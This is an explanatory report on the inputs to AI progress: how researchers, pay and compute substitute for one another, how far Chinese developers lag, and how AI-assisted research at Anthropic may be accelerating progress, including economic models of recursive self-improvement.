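Much of what a developer learns never appears in its papers. Researchers who have trained a large model know which data they threw away, which changes failed and what to do when a run goes wrong. People in the Chinese industry call this knowledge a "recipe", which covers the size of the model, the mixture of data and the order of training stages. A company that hires someone with this knowledge can skip many failed experiments. 智能涌现 describes candidates who give away their team's methods as early as the job interview.

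The same article gives examples of researchers who changed companies. ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pre-training at Alibaba, in the second half of 2024, and soon made rapid progress on models that handle images and video, which became the basis of its Seedance video model. Another researcher went from Zhipu, known for coding agents, to Moonshot AI, where he worked on post-training for coding agents. The timing fits the idea that the researchers brought know-how with them, but it doesn't show how well ByteDance or Moonshot AI would have done with their existing staff.

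Hiring experienced people was not enough to put Meta in the lead. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, whose co-founder came to run Meta's new superintelligence lab, and it hired several researchers from OpenAI, including one who had worked on o1. When GPT-6 Astra came out more than a year later, OpenAI led the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Anthropic close behind.

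In one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures in 宁明亮Seerning (2026), *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. The new staff may still have contributed. Know-how may also belong partly to teams, in which case a person who leaves takes only some of it.

Many people have moved between the other leading developers. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm SignalFire that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Within three days in June 2026, John Jumper, who led Google DeepMind's work on the protein model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI.

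Researchers who change jobs probably contribute more to catch-up progress than to frontier progress, because the methods they bring with them have already worked. They can still advance the frontier if two developers have solved different parts of a problem and a move gives one of them both solutions. The effect of job moves is also hard to separate from that of distillation and published papers, through which a follower can learn many of the same things.

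### Why pay and headcount are weak measures

If employers know what researchers are worth, pay should reflect it. Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido* reports that OpenAI's London office, which averaged 110 staff, cost £2.3 million per employee in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure. About two-thirds of the 2025 cost was in shares. Across the whole company, share awards averaged $1.5 million each for about 4,000 people, or roughly $6 billion in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research compute that year. By cost alone, people are an input of similar size to research compute, though many of them do not do research.

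The most famous offers are disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta denied that these were typical, and Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved to Meta, said he had not received one. A better-supported case is that of Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's foundation-model team. Meta reportedly offered him more than $200 million over several years.

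宁明亮Seerning argues that such offers reflect what the employer would lose if a rival hired the researcher. Part of the pay is then for keeping the researcher away from a competitor, which helps the employer but does nothing for AI progress overall. He also expects the premium to change when the bottleneck shifts, even if the researcher is as good as before.

Pay also rises with the size of the compute budget. If a developer spends $100 million on experiments, a team that gets 10 percent more out of each one saves it $10 million. At a developer that spends $5 billion, the same team saves $500 million, so that developer can afford to pay far more for the same skill.

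Share prices distort the figures further, because they can change the value of an employee's options without any change in the employee's contribution. Anthropic's outstanding employee options let holders buy shares at an average of $2.89 each. An option at that price was worth about $23 at the share price in an April 2026 sale, and would be worth about $71 at the $74 listing price used in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

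Headcount is a flawed measure for different reasons. It counts a member of DeepSeek's core team the same as someone who worked on a single paper. It would show almost no change at Meta in a year when more than 700 research scientists arrived and a similar number left. It also leaves out work done by AI, which wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026.

Citation counts are an imperfect guide to researchers' quality because they partly measure success after the fact. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in the 2025 edition of the Hoover study and 681 a year later, though the pool of authors had also grown. Johnston and Zegart attribute some of the rise to how quickly other researchers cited DeepSeek's own 2025 papers. A few very prominent people can also dominate a team's average. In the earlier edition, written with Stanford HAI, the 265 people behind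 OpenAI's o1 had a median of 338 citations but an average of 4,403.

### Talent follows compute

Successful developers tend to have both leading researchers and a great deal of compute, partly because the compute attracts the researchers. According to 世界新聞網's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*, even senior engineers at Meta may accept a lower position at Anthropic to work on frontier models. ByteDance tries to offer 50 percent more than OpenAI or Anthropic, but many researchers still prefer to stay with American companies, partly for the frontier work.

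Researchers also gain some of their skill from access to compute. Nobody can learn to manage a training run on ten thousand chips without working somewhere that has them. 智能涌现 cites Liu Yu, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime. He had trained models on more than 4,000 GPUs when few people in China had used even a thousand, and many investors sought him out when he left to start a company. Skilled researchers can therefore attract money to buy more compute. Moonshot AI has raised more than a billion dollars since Yang founded it.

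A small model shows why this makes talent's contribution so hard to estimate. Suppose a developer's capability A depends on its compute C and its research talent R:

A = a × ln C + b × ln R

Here a and b are the returns to compute and to talent. Now suppose that talent follows compute exactly, so that R is proportional to C^m. Then ln C equals ln R divided by m, apart from a constant, and the first equation becomes:

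A = (a/m + b) × ln R + constant

Comparing developers reveals only the sum in brackets. If m is 0.5 and the sum is 2, talent might contribute nothing (a = 1, b = 0) or a lot (a = 0.5, b = 1), and the data would look identical. Real developers don't match talent to compute this exactly, so some information remains, but there are only a few of them and they publish neither number. The evidence supports the view that using a large compute budget well requires experienced people, but it doesn't support any particular figure for their share of progress.

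Cases where talent changes but compute doesn't would be more informative. Apple's core foundation-model team had only 50 to 60 people when Pang left in July 2025, and several of his colleagues followed him to Meta. Apple then reorganised the team and hired a new head of AI, so any later change in its models would have several possible causes.

A sudden change in visa rules could be a cleaner test of how much skilled researchers matter, because it would move researchers for reasons unrelated to any developer's compute. It is too early to use the recent US restrictions that way. As EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* points out, many of the researchers in the 2025 conference data decided where to study or work years before those restrictions took effect.

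## Can research effort make up for scarce compute?

Leading researchers and large compute budgets usually go together, which makes it hard to tell whether one could replace the other. Chinese developers offer a partial test. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chip-making equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). China had plenty of skilled researchers but would find it harder to get chips. However, researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

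### Why researchers need compute

Experiment compute is the computation that developers use to test research ideas, as distinct from the final training run that produces the released model. Final runs account for the smaller part of spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took research budgets from the documents that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), published when they went public. They estimated that final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. For OpenAI in 2024, the figure was 9.6 percent of about $5 billion.

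The rest paid for experiments, generating synthetic data, and training models that the companies never released. The shares are of spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

Developers do much of their testing on small models because it is cheap. A developer whose experiment budget is nine times the cost of its final run can test nine ideas at full size, or 9,000 at a thousandth of the cost each. The small tests are better value only if their results also hold for large models, and often they don't. Filtering web text helps when compute is limited, but Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models can do better on the raw text. Conversely, Sanderson and colleagues found that multi-query attention did a lot of harm in the smaller model they tested and very little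 in the larger one, so a developer that tested only small models might have dropped it too soon. Developers therefore also run larger trials, which Epoch AI says they often call "derisking runs", before a final run.

### How far can labour replace compute?

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much a given mix of inputs produces. A common one is:

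F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, H is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important term is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a developer minimizing its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits effective research effort. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × H^(1−γ).

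Suppose research effort and compute both start at 1 and have equal weights, so output is also 1. The developer then increases its research staff to ten times its original size, with equally good researchers, but gets no more compute. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. The table shows the results for other cases.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10× labour | Output with 100× labour | Labour needed to offset a tenfold cut in compute |
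|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 10× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 2.8× |

With an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, output can never go above 2, however many people the developer hires. The last column applies to a developer that can't buy chips. Depending on σ, that developer might need fewer than three times as many researchers to catch up, or might be unable to catch up by hiring at all.

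Adding 10 percent more researchers raises output by just under 5 percent in all three rows, so small changes are almost no help in telling which case applies. Estimating σ requires data in which the inputs or their prices changed a lot.

### One dataset, two opposite answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses large changes in the price of compute to make the first estimate of σ for leading AI developers. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether a shortage of chips would limit a sudden abundance of AI systems that do research, but σ matters for human researchers too. Their 27 yearly observations cover headcount, pay, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

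Their first version follows directly from the definition of σ:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to that of labour, developers use about six times as much compute per employee. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As those models grow, each useful experiment takes more compute. This adds a term for training compute, T:

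ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the developer also ran more experiments.

The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. If compute halves in price while the largest training runs grow tenfold, a unit of compute becomes cheaper but a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much. In the data, spending on compute rose relative to spending on wages. Under the first version, compute had become cheaper, so this is what we would expect if it could replace labour. Under the second, it had become more expensive, so the rise suggests that developers couldn't do without it.

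Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. If the first were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second relies more heavily on their weakest data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance and puts training compute on both sides of the equation. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

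The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, with a different calculation of compute prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive. It suggests that developers give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

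### How much compute did past inventions take?

The history of individual inventions provides evidence that doesn't depend on σ. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. Where the original papers gave enough detail, Barnett added up the operations used in each innovation's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. For comparison, an H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second.

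| Innovation | Year | Compute used in experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's parameters, and the values used to update them, across many chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | Not known |
| DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Not known |

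The Transformer came from experiments on a single machine with eight GPUs, together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some needed a large number of chips, but only for a short time.

Barnett then found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. He concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough chips.

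That conclusion is more convincing for the past than for the future. Excluding innovations that took almost no computation, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Of the catalogue's eight innovations from 2024, seven took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over a tenth of what DeepMind used to train Gopher. A cap at GPT-2's level would have ruled out all seven. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett accepts that a cap at that level might slow progress.

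Half of the innovations also don't necessarily account for half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the two most valuable changes were the Transformer, which took little compute to invent, and the corrected ratio of model size to data, which was among the more compute-intensive innovations. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a team with eight GPUs could invent it but could not have seen most of its value.

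The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method holds up in larger models, so each innovation took more compute than listed. But researchers under a compute cap would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Researchers can often come up with an idea using little compute, but they need much more to find out which ideas to trust in an expensive training run. Developers with few chips are at the greatest disadvantage in this testing.

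### What DeepSeek's efficiency came from

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, with training compute of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative figure for o1 that is ten times higher. If that is right, ordinary progress explains only part of the difference, because even if methods improve 10-fold a year, four months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about two.

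Some of the saving came from DeepSeek's own ideas. Multi-head latent attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, five came from DeepSeek, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. The published experiments behind those five used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, roughly a sixth of the compute in V3's final run. Developing these ideas therefore took a lot of chips as well as staff trained largely in China.

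The other 12 innovations came from elsewhere. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that reasoning training worked, which made spending compute on it less risky. Such copying can be fast. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But American developers can copy too, especially when Chinese companies publish their methods and models. Copying also hasn't removed the need for experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their research compute on things other than final training runs.

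In the Epoch AI analysis, Anson Ho doubts that developers with little compute innovate faster than the leaders. Scarcity may push them to try riskier ideas that save compute. But scaling laws and reasoning models both came from companies with a lot of compute, and these companies can also pay researchers more.

Distillation is the advantage that helps followers most, because the leaders have no stronger public model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Denain and Wu report that MiniMax alone collected over 13 million exchanges. OpenAI makes similar complaints in a statement quoted in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse*, which describes networks of unauthorised resellers that help Chinese companies get around its controls. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

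DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by training them on R1's outputs. The distilled models reached scores on GPQA Diamond that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute, and scores on a mathematics benchmark that would have taken more than 100 times as much. But the small models scored far below R1. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 62.1 percent for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent for one with 1.5 billion. Both tests are also narrow. Across a broad range of abilities, Ho guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

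Finally, the export controls never cut Chinese developers off from advanced chips. To estimate MiniMax's and Z.ai's costs, Denain and Wu assume that both companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. Chinese companies have also smuggled chips and rented them in data centres abroad. DeepSeek's success therefore shows only what good researchers can do with fewer chips. Nobody has published the data needed to work out how much of R1's efficiency came from each source.

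### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best Chinese models have stayed behind the best American ones, though only by months, so research effort has not fully made up for the shortage of chips. The main estimates of this gap come from Epoch AI, CAISI (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings NDTV reports. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* adds a later Epoch AI figure, from autumn 2026.

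| Source | Models compared with the frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| UK institute, via NDTV | Open-weight models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI (2026) | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| UK institute, via NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
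| Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The gap between US and Chinese models varies far more across individual benchmarks. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that the gap on the LiveBench test had fallen from 15 percent earlier in the year to 3 percent by October. Yet on Artificial Analysis's index in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse.

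Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested. The estimates in months use many tests, so they are a better guide than any single benchmark. They show no clear trend since 2023.

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A rough calculation shows how much lag a compute shortage alone would cause. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods, and both increase their compute fourfold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold, and the follower reaches the leader's current level in 11 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, it takes seven and a half months.

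The measured lag is at or slightly below the bottom of that range. With copied methods and distillation included, Chinese developers therefore seem to get at least as much from each unit of compute as the leaders do, but less than ten times as much. The comparison is rough because other Chinese companies may have more compute than MiniMax and Z.ai, and spending isn't the same as training compute. Still, it fits Ho's view that efficiency can narrow a tenfold gap in compute but probably not close it.

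Chinese companies now find it harder both to get chips and to use distillation. The US has tightened its rules on renting chips to them through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which makes it harder to copy. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it, because they took effect at about the same time.

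## What changes when AI does the research?

A developer that wants more research done normally has to hire more researchers. If AI can do part of the work, the developer can instead buy chips and run more copies of its model, so compute does work that used to require talent. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That was almost six times the company's number of employees.

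AI agents that do research need inference compute, in addition to the compute used to train models and test ideas. Better methods let the same chips run more agents, or let each agent do harder tasks, and the agents can then help find still better methods. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. It might speed up progress by a fixed amount or make progress keep accelerating, depending on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

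### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

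METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3× or 3×.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the result that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

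Some of this acceleration appears only in models that the public can't use. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7× when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. thezvi notes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that the trend jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise didn't change.

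The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1× to 2.9× across different choices, and 1.4× when the data include other developers' models. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower 1.4× figure. Anthropic's earlier results may understate how fast it was progressing, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If the first is right, 1.9× is too high.

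The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so research on less clearly defined problems may not have sped up as much. The assessment also covers only one company. Still, METR's team had not expected the finding of a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. It tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, the simplest reading is that AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

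Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Even with that evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

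Compute could still have contributed to the faster progress even if training compute didn't grow any faster. Agents also need chips, and Anthropic's total spending on compute kept growing. A study that compares models by their training compute would attribute the faster progress to better methods, without counting the compute used to run the agents that helped develop those methods.

### How much of the research does Claude lead?

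Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published two months before METR's assessment, measured how much of the company's research AI was doing. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI leads and completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

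In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5, the level at which AI identifies a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced the ratings:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents.
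2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. Separate Claude models then assigned the automation levels.

Claude gathered the evidence and graded it, so a tendency to overrate AI's contribution could affect both steps. The index is more useful for tracking change over time, as long as Anthropic keeps the graders and categories the same.

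The share of the work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up the work. If a project's steps happen one after another, and AI instantly completes the steps that used to take 26 percent of the time, the project still takes 74 percent as long, so it finishes only 1.35 times as fast. Much of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from work on which Claude collaborates without leading. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though they also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

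### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress without any help from training compute, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the reasons. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from both training compute and better methods. If each accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress and compute's contribution stayed the same, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra puts the figure at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

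Finding better methods takes both labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that their elasticity of substitution is 1, so research output grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the boost needed today is 10×.

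Anthropic employees gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, where those using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

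The amount of code is another rough check. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa presented this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

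Cotra's 10× figure depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, extra labour can at most double research output, so labour alone could not produce a threefold improvement. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, then either a shortage of experiment compute holds research back less than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment.

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and the company said in its stock-market filing that it might do so imminently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models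 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### When would progress keep accelerating?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that even if AI could do all the research, progress could instead slow down if each new idea were enough harder to find than the last.

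The paper defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. METR's finding does not show that this has happened, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. In the paper's basic model, the condition is:

e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

All three terms are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent:

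- e₁ is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the amount of efficiency that researchers add each year. Past ideas can help with new ones, but the easiest ideas also run out.
- e₂ is the effect of AI capabilities on that yearly addition.
- e₃ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities.

If the sum is exactly 1, doubling efficiency also doubles the amount added each year, so efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. That percentage rises over time if the sum is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, e₁ alone has been well below 1, which is why steady progress has needed more and more research effort.

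With invented values of 0.5 for e₁, 1 for e₂ and 0.4 for e₃, the sum is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful for research and e₂ rises to 1.5, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates. The condition can therefore start to hold as models improve, and can stop holding if the research runs into a new bottleneck.

The paper translates the condition into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To meet it, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, the gain has been about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents. The best models now gain about 15 points a year. Compounded over that many points, a 9 percent gain per point makes research 3.6 times as productive, and a 15 percent gain makes it about 8 times as productive.

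By this estimate, the feedback loop was too weak in September 2026 to sustain an acceleration, though the paper finds ample evidence that it was getting stronger. The 9 percent figure is a rough estimate that relies on engineers' self-reported productivity, and it predates METR's assessment.

### Two conditions for acceleration with fixed compute

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, distinguishes improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. Standard models of research add up everyone's effort as if it were interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and assumes that many copies of a weak AI model likewise can't replace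 a strong one.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of them that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The tasks are complements, so the tasks that only humans can do limit how much the others contribute.

The table applies Tadepalli's formula to invented amounts of AI labour, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, as in the paper's calibration. Output is scaled so that human researchers working alone would produce 1.

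| AI labour, relative to human labour | Research output if AI can do 50% of tasks | Research output if AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 |

If AI can do half the tasks, increasing its labour from ten times the human amount to an unlimited amount raises output only from 4.3 to 5.9, because people still have to do the other half. In the first row, being able to do more tasks doesn't raise output, because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more of them.

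An acceleration with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers therefore needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough:

Efficiency return = λη/β > 1

Capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

When AI technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The remaining term, λ, is at most 1, and a lower value means that researchers duplicate more of one another's work.

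Each return compares what research produces with what further research requires. If the efficiency return is above 1, doubling cumulative research more than doubles the AI labour available from the same chips. The capability return concerns the last row of the table, the most research that people could do with unlimited AI labour.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months. As the time horizon grows, fewer research tasks are too long for AI. Tadepalli combines that trend with data on how long tasks take people and gets a return of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate of the efficiency return, based on earlier studies of algorithmic progress, is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. With a return of 1.07, doubling all past research would multiply the available AI labour by 2.1, just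 above the factor of 2 required.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew each input at random from its plausible range. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of them. The result depends heavily on one disputed input, the yearly rate of efficiency progress, and this dependence matters more than the 49 percent itself. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

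Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten or more. Some of them measure the compute needed to train a model, while Tadepalli's condition concerns the compute needed to run AI researchers, and the two can fall at different rates.

### What could hold AI researchers back?

Adding agents helps less if research is hard to divide. Ten agents can test ten separate ideas at once, but if the second experiment depends on the result of the first, nine of them have to wait or do something else. They may also unknowingly try the same idea. In Tadepalli's model, the parameter λ represents this loss. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as much research to double the pace of progress.

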